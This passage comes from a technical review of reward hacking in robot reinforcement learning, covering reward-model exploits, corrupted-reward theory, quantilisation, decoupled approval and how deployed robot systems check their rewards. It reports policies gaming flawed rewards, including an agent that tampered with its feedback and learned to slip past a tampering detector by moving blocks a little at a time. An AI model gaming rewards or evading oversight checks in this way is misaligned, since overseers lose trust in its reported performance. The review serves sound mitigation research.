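In the second *CriticHack* task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lies nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by position rather than colour, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. A wrong-object stack replaced a correct stack, whereas in the drawer task the error could replace any other execution.

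That changes the comparison. Training will favour the wrong cube if wrong-object stacks score higher than correct ones, and the overall mean no longer matters. Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before they trained anything:

| Arrangement | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Before training | After Robometer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | More | 20% | 69% |
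| Target in second position, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red or blue decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |

Robometer scored stacks from the second position higher, whichever cube the robot stacked. The robot therefore learned to stack a near-red decoy when the decoy was in that position. When the target was there instead, the same bias led the robot to learn the correct behaviour, and success rose to 88%. In the third arrangement, the blue decoy increased colour's effect on the score, and the policy chose by position in the same way with both decoys.

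These are the most impressive predictions in the paper, because swapping the cubes was enough to reverse the result. But the rule is easy to misapply. In the second arrangement, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52, above the overall mean of 0.34, so an engineer using the drawer version of the rule would have predicted more of them. Instead, they disappeared. To choose the right comparison, an engineer has to know which behaviours the policy trades off against each other.

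### When success falls as well

Under strong optimisation, the highest scores decide the result and the overall mean stops mattering. If a type of failure scores highest, training eventually replaces successes with it. The second drawer policy started with 23.0% success and 16.6% wrong-object failures. Robometer gave its wrong-object failures an average score of 0.70 and its successes 0.63. In the same simplified calculation as before, as optimisation strengthens, success first rises to 36% at $\beta = 0.5$, then falls to 4% at $\beta = 0.02$, with wrong-object failures making up the other 96%.

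Luo and colleagues observed this in a more restricted experiment. They used a diffusion policy, which generates each movement by gradually refining random noise. They froze the network and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise patterns, so the policy could quickly concentrate on whatever scored best. In two runs with Robometer and one learning algorithm, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64 executions, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 restricted training runs, which covered both tasks, two reward models and two algorithms. The tilt's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes.

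Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave an early warning in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that stronger optimisation can increase the harm from a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. For five of the nine rewards, agents got low true reward, and in four of those cases the drop came suddenly at a certain network size.

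In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which briefly slowed the cars behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway never had to brake, but the stopped car never finished its journey. Longer training, finer control and better observations could also lower the true reward in some settings.

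Most of these rewards had flawed objectives rather than faulty measurements. One is closer to the Roomba with no rear bumper, because it measured speed only near the junction. Pan and colleagues found that hacking occurred even when the flawed and true rewards had a strong positive correlation across executions, so a good correlation is no more reassuring than a good AUROC. In four of the nine cases, however, the true reward did not fall as capability increased.

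They also tried to detect bad policies after training by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted one. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. A robot with better hardware or a larger network may therefore need a more accurate reward than its predecessor, and it may be hard to tell from behaviour alone when the old reward is no longer accurate enough.

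### A check before training

If the starting policy's executions predict the problem, an engineer can look for it before training. Luo and colleagues propose these steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on a set of test scenes.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every execution with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the executions they compete with.

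The check takes 120 to 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for one training run. If a physical robot needed a minute per execution, including the time to reset the scene, the check would take 2 to 8.5 hours and the training run 84. Labelling the executions requires no human work in simulation, but on hardware a person has to watch the videos.

The predictions were correct in all nine of the team's studies, five with a predicted increase in wrong-object failures and four without. The team made seven of the predictions before training. The nine studies share two tasks and mostly use the same reward model, so they are not fully independent.

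The check covers only failures that the starting policy already produces and that the engineer has thought to label. If the policy opens the upper drawer once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 512 will probably contain no such execution. A behaviour that emerges only during training, like the spinning arm, would not appear. The labels also have to distinguish the likely exploit from other failures. An engineer who divided executions only into successes and failures would have seen a mean score of about 0.25 for failures, below the overall mean, and would have approved the reward.

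### Putting the other objects back

If the check fails, the reward has to change. A classifier can replace the reward model if someone can label enough executions to train it. Luo and colleagues trained one for the drawer task on 384 labelled executions. On average, it scored wrong-object failures lower than executions overall. Policies trained on its scores from the second starting point raised their success rate by 15.8 points, with no increase in wrong-object failures.

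Their other repair needs no labels. After each execution, the program returns to the eight moments that Robometer receives as images. For each one, it restores the simulator's state, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and re-renders the image for Robometer to score. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new image shows that drawer where it began, with the arm pulling at nothing. The mean score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the mean for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

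Training on this re-rendered reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same results as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where training on Robometer's reward had led the robot to stack the decoy, three new runs ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

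Two control experiments help explain why the method works. When the program redrew the pictures without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still multiplied, so redrawing alone does not explain the improvement. The team also tried a cruder rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. In the drawer task, the starting policy had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

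The repair needs a simulator that can restore and redraw a scene, so it can't be applied directly to images from a physical camera. It also needs a list of the objects that each instruction names. Because the repair erases every effect on other objects, a robot that opens the right drawer but knocks over a vase would get the full reward. This might cause trouble in a cluttered kitchen, though it caused little in the drawer task, where the share of executions that opened the upper drawer, successful or not, rose by 4.7 points, compared with 15.7 under ordinary Robometer training.

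Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from only two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward, and hardware trials of only the drawer task. All the failures they studied involve the wrong object. The tilt applies to any kind of reward error, but nobody has yet shown that the check works as well for a hovering hand or a peg inside a wall.

### What a KL penalty prevents

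The formula also implies a limit on how much training with a KL penalty can amplify an exploit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no execution can be more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely at the optimum as it was before training, which is 7.4 times for $\beta = 0.5$. An exploit that occurs once in a million executions under the starting policy would still be extremely rare after training, but a wrong-object failure that already makes up 14% of executions could become much more common. KL penalties therefore protect best against rare exploits, which a check before training is likely to miss. They also limit the growth of rare successes by the same factor.

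A stronger penalty on moving away from the starting policy makes the rise in common failures smaller but does not prevent it. In the study of the second drawer policy, Luo and colleagues measured how far the policies trained on Robometer had moved after each quarter of training. After the first quarter, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. By the end, the policies had moved nearly five times as far, and the increases were 8.4 and 3.8 points. With the first starting policy, runs trained on true completion moved almost as far as runs trained on Robometer, but wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, compared with 10.2 for Robometer. The direction in which the reward pushed the policy mattered much more than the distance. Quantilisation, which chooses at random among high-scoring behaviours instead of maximising the score, is another way to limit how strongly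 a policy is optimised for its reward.

The guarantee for rare exploits fails if rewards have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses rewards that equal the true value plus an error. The result depends on the error's tail, which describes how quickly larger errors become rarer. If the tail is light, as in a bell curve, and the error is independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit, provided the true value has no ceiling. If the tail is heavy, some policies earn arbitrarily high observed reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and achieving no more true value than it does.

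The trick is to produce an enormous error very occasionally. Suppose the starting policy earns a false reward of $t$ or more with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy that does so with probability $10/t$ gains about 10 in average reward. Its KL distance is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{10/t}{1/t^2}\right) = \frac{10}{t}\,\ln(10\,t),$$

which is 0.09 for $t = 1{,}000$ and less than 0.0002 for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The larger the error, the less the policy has to change to profit from it.

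Kwa and colleagues tested reward models for language and found tails that looked light. They point out that a bounded reward avoids the extreme case, and Robometer's probabilities are bounded. But robots also learn from rewards for speed, height or force, and a fault in a simulator's contact calculation or in a motion sensor can make those rewards very large. The simulated sensor malfunction that added more than 4,000 to the reward is an example of this danger. Capping the reward at the highest value a real execution could earn is a simple precaution, but it would not help with the drawers, where every score was already between 0 and 1 and the error depended on what the robot did.

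### What several reward models prevent

An engineer could also average the scores of several reward models to keep a policy from exploiting an error that only one model makes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on language models. They trained reward models that differed only in their random starting points and found that the models gave similar scores to familiar text but different scores to the text that optimisation produced. Groups of five gave better results than single models, especially when the members had gone through separate general training before learning the task. But the policies still exploited errors that all five models shared. Language models trained on factuality scores wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained on quality scores wrote summaries that were too long.

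Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. If $J$ judges each have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the error of their mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Averaging the scores of five independent judges cuts the variance to 20% of a single judge's. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five leaves 60% of the variance, and averaging a hundred still leaves just over 50%. The same limit applies to redundant sensors that share a cause of failure.

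Afrin and Shihab prove that agreement between judges can't guarantee that their scores are accurate. If every judge overrates an execution by the same amount, their scores are the same as if they had correctly rated a better one. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the group, such as a measurement of where the drawer ended up. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve arithmetic problems from the judgements of several models. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but after an initial improvement, true accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

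The drawer data suggest that robot judges share errors too. Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.61, against 0.32 overall, and RoboReward gave them 0.95, against 0.79 overall. Averaging the two judges' scores would give wrong-object failures 0.78, against about 0.56 overall. Luo and colleagues didn't train on such an average, but their rule would predict more wrong-object failures if they did, because both judges err in the same direction.

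## What an agent can learn from corrupted rewards

The check on the drawer task needed a person to label executions as successes or failures. Everitt and colleagues asked what an algorithm can learn without such help when some of its rewards are wrong. They answered with theorems, each of which depends on assumptions about the errors.

They measure failure by regret, the loss of true reward described earlier. Let $\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$ be the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in $t$ steps in world $\mu$, where a "world" includes both the true rewards and the errors in observing them. Then

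$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t) = \max_{\pi'} \dot G_t(\mu,\pi') - \dot G_t(\mu,\pi).$$

The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so the theorems use worst-case regret, the largest regret a policy has in any world the designers consider possible. An agent learns successfully if its regret per step falls towards zero.

### Two worlds with the same observed rewards

If the designers make no assumptions about the true rewards or the errors, then by the no-free-lunch theorem every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

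The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. If a state has true reward $\dot R$ in one world, it has $1-\dot R$ in the other, and the errors differ so that the observed rewards stay the same. For the house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower, the pair looks like this:

| | Observed reward | True reward, original world | True reward, mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
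| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the mirror world, the shower reading is correct and the kitchen reading is too high. The robot cannot learn which world it is in, however long it practices. If it stays in the kitchen, its regret per step is 0 in the original world and 0.8 in the mirror world. If it stays in the shower, these figures are reversed. If it divides its time equally, its regret is 0.4 in both worlds, which is the lowest worst-case regret possible.

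In general, let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest total true rewards that any policy can get in the original world. A policy that gets $G$ there gets $t-G$ in the mirror world, where the best possible total is $t-m$. Its regret is therefore $M-G$ in the original world and $G-m$ in the mirror world. These add up to $M-m$, the largest regret possible in the original world, so at least one of them is at least half of $M-m$.

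A person would dismiss the mirror world because people know what a house robot is for. The theorem shows that someone has to supply knowledge about the errors, because the rewards alone don't contain it. With that knowledge, a robot may still be able to learn from faulty sensors.

### An agent that allows for errors

The obvious next step is to assume that errors are rare and let the agent reason about them. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt, meaning their observed rewards may be wrong. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other, can stay in any state, and high rewards are common. At least half the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

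A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible world and updates these probabilities as it observes rewards. It maximises expected true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. Even so, with $n$ states that might be corrupt, its worst-case regret per step can approach $1 - 1/n$, the same as for an agent that maximises observed reward.

Suppose a house has ten places with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the agent most likely settles on the one with the observed reward of 1. In the worst case, that place has a true reward of 0.1, and the place with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two observed rewards are wrong, but the agent gets 0.9 less reward at every step than it could. With 100 places and observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, it could lose 0.99 per step.

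The agent can't correct this mistake because it observes each state's reward only while it is in that state. If the observed reward in a corrupt state is 1, it will be 1 on every visit, and no observation from another state will contradict it. Reasoning about corruption helps only if some evidence distinguishes corrupt states from sound ones.

Worst-case regret is a harsh standard because it ignores how unlikely the worst world may be. If faults occurred in random places, an agent that assumed they were rare would usually do well. But training pushes an agent toward high observed rewards, so the agent tends to find faults that inflate them.

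### Judging a state from elsewhere

The remedy is *decoupled feedback*, which lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a hall, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and observations from at most one of the rooms are wrong. Each pair below gives the kitchen's reward first and the hall's second:

| Kind of feedback | Observed from the kitchen | Observed from the hall | Possible true rewards |
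|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the robot can conclude that the true rewards are (0, 1), because any other answer would mean that observations from both rooms were wrong, which the assumption excludes. With ordinary feedback, the true rewards could also be (0, 0), if the hall's 1 is an error, or (1, 1), if the kitchen's 0 is. The robot can rule out only (1, 0).

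The two rooms settled the matter because they agreed. If they had disagreed, the robot could not have known which to believe. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can always learn the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward from one of the following:

- at least one vantage point that the designers know to be safe
- more than $2q$ vantage points, when at most $q$ are corrupt.

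In the second case a majority vote is always right, because at least $q+1$ observations are correct and at most $q$ are wrong. Once the agent knows the true rewards, its regret per step can fall to zero.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets this condition only if no state is corrupt. A robot can meet it by returning to the laboratory for a careful human evaluation of what it did elsewhere, because the laboratory is a safe vantage point. Learning from a person's actions meets it less reliably, because those actions mostly carry information about states within easy reach, so too few vantage points may cover a given state.

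A robot vacuum cleaner with a bumper only at the front, like the Roomba that learned to drive backwards, can't detect collisions behind it with the bumper. An overhead camera that never missed a collision would be enough by itself to detect them. If no instrument is that reliable but at most one can be wrong about any collision, the robot needs three, such as the bumper and two overhead cameras. When the robot reverses into a chair, both cameras detect the collision and the bumper doesn't, so the robot can go with the majority. The theorem is about the number of states rather than instruments, but the majority argument is the same.

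Suppose a robot reverses into a wall under a table. The tabletop hides the collision from both cameras and the bumper doesn't register it, so a majority vote of the three sensors counts the run as collision-free. If each sensor independently made mistakes 5% of the time, the majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time, but for collisions under the table it is wrong every time. An accelerometer that detects the jolt would be outvoted three to one. It helps only if an engineer knows that it is reliable for collisions and lets it overrule the other sensors.

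The program that combines the evidence also has to use it properly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this with a version of the mirror-world problem. In a game with two buttons, the reported payouts suddenly swap, either because the real payouts changed or because the scorekeeper began reporting the opposite of every result. The reports are identical in both cases, but one independently verified round is enough to tell them apart, since a false scorekeeper in this game stays false. When given a verified round, the larger language models in the test nearly always recognised a false scorekeeper. But one of them, the 72-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 series, accused an honest scorekeeper in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason in writing, which may have made the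 task harder.

### Feedback on an action the robot did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned decoupling into a practical training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the policy generates two actions independently. The agent performs one, $a$, and a supervisor rates the other, $k$. The rating, called approval, covers the long-term consequences of $k$, so the algorithm doesn't need to add up later rewards.

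Suppose that action $a$ leads to a state in which a fault adds $c$ to any rating. Ordinary training would credit $a$ with the extra reward and repeat it. Here the observed rating is $\delta(s,k) + c$, where $\delta(s,k)$ is the honest rating, and it affects only the probability of $k$. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent, the effect of $c$ averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

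The team tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The program stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks in that world, so the agent could change its feedback by pushing a block.

| Training | Episodes with corrupted feedback | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
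| Approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, and decoupling cut the remaining corruption by two thirds. The detector had caught all of an earlier agent's tampering, but the agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

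The method requires a supervisor who can judge actions accurately in advance. The experiment used a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, which a robot with a new task wouldn't have. The fault must also add the same amount whichever action the supervisor rates. If a camera overrated only grasping movements, the error would depend on $k$ and would no longer average out.

### Errors that stand out

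An agent may be able to recognise some corrupt states without another vantage point. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that true reward changes gradually, so that the rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, on a measure the designer chooses. A corrupt state is a spike that breaks this rule more than any sound state does. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they break the rule and marks them as corrupt, worst first, until the rest are consistent. It then gives each marked state the lowest reward that the rule allows, given its sound neighbours.

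On a grid of 25 squares, an ordinary agent went straight to a corrupt corner and earned a true reward of 48. An agent with the correction earned 64, the same as one trained on the true rewards, but needed about twice as many episodes.

This could work for a reward based on a robot's walking speed, where a sudden jump is suspicious. It is unsuitable for the memory card task, where real success also causes a sudden jump, because a card half a millimetre short of its final position earns 0 and a fully inserted card earns 1.

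### Choosing at random among good options

When no second source of evidence exists, an agent can still protect itself with quantilisation, the random choice among high-scoring options mentioned earlier, which Taylor proposed. In the simplest version, which Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, picks at random one whose observed reward is at least $\delta$, and stays there. Under the same assumptions of an easy environment and at most $q$ corrupt states out of $|\mathcal S|$, the best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, and the long-run regret per step is at most

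$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{q}{|\mathcal S|}}\right)^2 .$$

If one state in a hundred is corrupt, the threshold is 0.9. Since high rewards are common, at least ten states score 0.9 or more. At most one of them is corrupt, so an agent that picks one of them at random has at least a 90% chance of choosing a state truly worth 0.9 or more. Its expected true reward is therefore at least 0.81, and its regret is at most 0.19. With two corrupt states, its regret is at most 0.26, whereas an agent that maximises reward could have a regret of 0.99.

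In the paper's experiments, an agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. The average true rewards over 100 runs were:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, $\delta=0.2$ | Quantilising, $\delta=0.5$ | Quantilising, $\delta=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
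| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that favours the highest predicted reward, got stuck on the corrupt tile. Softmax chooses actions randomly but still favours those that lead to the corrupt tile, so randomness alone isn't enough. The quantilising agents did much better on average, though results varied widely between runs. The formula's threshold of 0.8 did poorly with a single goal, in a grid where high rewards were uncommon.

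Most robots can't earn reward by staying in one state, so they would have to choose at random among high-scoring policies. This gives no protection if those policies all collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the policies to draw reward from different states. However, their algorithm must estimate the value of every possible policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

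*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tests a more practical version of quantilization that imitates only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, it earned more true reward than an agent that maximised a flawed reward. But it clearly beat plain imitation in only one of the three, when it copied the top 1% of demonstrations. The method's theoretical guarantee requires that the flawed reward overestimate performance rather than underestimate it.

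Quantilisation works best when errors are rare among the high-scoring options. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures were nearly as common as successes and scored almost as high, so a robot choosing at random from the two groups combined would open the wrong drawer about 45% of the time.

### Correcting random errors

Errors that strike at random allow a more direct repair. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a fraction $\rho_0$ of failures and wrongly rejects a fraction $\rho_1$ of successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces each observed reward $\tilde R$ with

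$$\frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}.$$

For the checker described earlier, which accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, an observed reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.14, so failures average 0 and successes average 1.

Wang and colleagues handle any number of reward levels with a *confusion matrix* $C$, whose entries are the probabilities that each true reward is observed as each possible reward. Multiplying the list of reward levels by $C^{-1}$ gives the corrected values. The robot then needs more practice, by a factor of up to about $1/\det(C)^2$, which is about 2 for this checker but 25 for one that is wrong 40% of the time in both directions. At a 50% error rate, the rewards carry no information and the matrix has no inverse.

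If nobody knows the error rates, the algorithm can estimate them from repeated reward readings for the same state and action. It takes the most common reading as true and counts how often the others differ. With heavy noise in CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, this method raised one algorithm's average score from 17 to 189 out of 200. But if glare hides the dirt every time, all the readings agree, so the estimated error rate is zero.

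*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to continuous rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies the correction to a vision-based judge of success. The correction could also work for a robot's judge, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for every kind of failure. For 0-or-1 rewards, the correction only stretches and shifts the scale, so if a judge accepts wrong-object failures more often than successes, those failures will still have the higher average reward afterwards.

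Even small differences in error rates between behaviours matter. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives each event its own sensor, with a fixed probability of detecting it. But a front bumper might detect 90% of collisions when the robot drives forwards and none when it reverses, and a single fixed probability can't describe both cases. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that one kind of random flipping, with a probability $p$ below one half, only shrinks the average update by a factor of $1-2p$, but cautions that this doesn't hold for faulty checkers in general.

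### Limits on the total corruption

Other theoretical work allows errors of any kind, even deliberate ones, but limits their total amount. Its guarantees cover *reward poisoning*, in which an attacker alters rewards to make the agent learn a policy the attacker has chosen. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) analyses which environments of a simplified mathematical kind are vulnerable to such attacks.

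*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) gives an early bound on regret over $T$ rounds that includes a $C\sqrt T$ term, where $C$ is the total corruption. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) improves the bound to roughly $\sqrt T + C$ without needing to know $C$ in advance. With 10,000 rounds and a total corruption of 50, ignoring constants, the $C\sqrt T$ term is 5,000 and the newer bound is 150.

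*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves that in some environments every algorithm has regret proportional to $C$. The guarantee is useful only if corruption becomes rarer as training goes on. Lint that blocks a sensor for 200 executions before a technician removes it adds a fixed amount to $C$, so its contribution to the average regret per execution shrinks as training continues. A permanent blind spot adds to $C$ every time the robot exploits it. If that happens in every execution, $C$ grows as fast as $T$, and the regret per execution may never fall.

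*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) allows corruption to continue indefinitely, but assumes that it affects each reward independently, with a probability below one half. A blind spot violates this assumption because the robot's own movements determine when it affects the reward.

### States and faults on a physical robot

Many of these results also assume a finite number of states that the agent can visit repeatedly. If an engineer divides the range of each joint in a six-joint arm into 20 positions, the arm has 64 million configurations. Visiting each for one second would take about two years, not counting the positions of any objects. A real robot has to generalise from states it has seen to similar ones, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how their conditions would change for an agent that does this. A physical robot also can't always return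 to an earlier state, since it may break a leg in a fall or shatter a glass by dropping it.

The theorems on decoupled feedback and quantilisation also assume that the agent knows which state it is in. A robot estimates its state from the same sensors that supply its reward. If its wheels slip, it may record a collision in the wrong part of the room, and a majority vote would then combine reports about different places.

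Finally, those theorems assume that errors are fixed, but a sunlit patch moves across the floor during the day, and a camera can shift when something bumps its stand. A vantage point that engineers found safe in March may be faulty by June, so they would have to keep repeating the test while the robot learned.

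## How working robot systems obtain and check their rewards

Despite these problems, robots trained by reward do work. They assemble computer parts, fold laundry and make espresso. IndustReal's policies fully inserted real pegs, gears and plugs in 83% of trials. Teams that train on hardware usually reward an outcome that is easy to check, keep a person beside the robot, and end training after a few hours or several hundred attempts.

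### An automatic label for grasping

QT-Opt, a Google system from 2018, learned to pick objects out of a bin. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that QT-Opt trained on more than 580,000 real grasps. Labeling them by hand at one minute each would have taken one person almost five years of full-time work, so the developers automated the labeling. After an attempt, the arm released whatever it held, and a program compared camera images from before and after the release. The grasp counted as a success if an object had appeared in the bin.

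This test relies on a physical consequence of grasping that is easier to photograph than the results of most other tasks. A hand that hovers in front of an object has nothing to drop, so it earns no reward. A moving shadow could still produce a false positive. The comparison also can't show whether the robot picked up a particular object, but QT-Opt didn't require that information.

### A trained classifier and a person at the controls

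Luo and colleagues named their memory card system HIL-SERL and trained it on 12 tasks, including assembling parts of an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard. For all but one task, a person created the reward by steering the arm through the task and pressing a button when it was complete. The button presses labelled the camera images used to train a classifier. For the remaining task, in which the robot whips a block out of a Jenga tower, a person labelled every attempt.

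| Task | Source of reward | Classifier accuracy | Training time | Success after imitation | Success after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Classifier | 95% | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Car dashboard | Classifier | 98% | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Timing belt | Classifier | 96% | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Jenga block | Person | n/a | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

Each of the 12 policies succeeded in all 100 test trials. The team also chained three policies to build the whole shelf, which worked in all 10 trials. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% for a single task and 26% for the whole shelf.

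A classifier with 95% accuracy can train a policy that never fails in testing. That accuracy is measured on a set of images, but the classifier judges new images ten times a second, and an attempt at the memory card task can last 100 steps. If each image of an unfinished task had an independent 1% chance of being misclassified as a success, 63% of failed 100-step attempts would earn at least one false reward. In practice, neighbouring images look alike, so errors tend to cluster in particular positions. The reported accuracies don't measure how many false rewards the policies received.

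Better evidence comes from a check that does not rely on the classifier. The computer booted after the robot had carried out the full sequence of motherboard tasks. This is only one demonstration, but the boot would probably have failed if a card had only looked inserted.

During training, a person takes over when the arm gets stuck or approaches a position from which it can't recover. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections of this kind, success fell to 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard, though it stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. With neither, success was 0% on all three tasks.

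Human help can also inflate the success rate recorded during training, because an attempt that a person rescues still ends in success. Luo and colleagues suspected that this had happened with the imitation method they used for comparison. Their own system needed fewer corrections over time and eventually none. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a later method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks and tests the final policies separately, without human intervention. Its training still starts with 20 human demonstrations and continues with corrections.

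### Human labels for laundry and coffee

A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out robot movements. The company Physical Intelligence improves such a model through practice with a method called RECAP. As Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe it, a person labels each attempt as a success or failure, and the program converts the label into rewards:

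$$
r_t =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{at the last step of a success},\\
-C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure},\\
-1 & \text{at every other step}.
\end{cases}
$$

Here $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the total reward still to come. For a successful attempt, this is minus the number of remaining steps. The program then calculates how much each action helped:

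$$
A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t),
$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. If $V$ predicts that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later predicts 330, then $A_t = -50 - 330 + 400 = 20$. The robot has gained 20 steps on the earlier prediction. The program marks an action as good if $A_t$ passes a threshold, which the team usually sets so that about 40% of the new data passes. The policy trains on good and bad actions alike, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot later performs the task, the program sets that input to "good".

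Experts took over during some attempts, and the program marked all their corrections as good. Each round of practice required a lot of data:

| Task | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Requirement for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds |
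| Cardboard boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Built, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds |
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | Served within 200 seconds, with no critical mistake such as a spill |

The final policies succeeded in over 90% of attempts at every task except varied laundry, which the team tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. For varied laundry and espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory.

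RECAP's value function is a learned judge, so it can overrate a state. If it gives a high value to a shirt that only looks neatly folded from above, training will lead the robot to produce that result more often. But if people then label those attempts as failures, the next version of the value function learns from the labels and should lower its estimate, a correction that a frozen reward model never gets.

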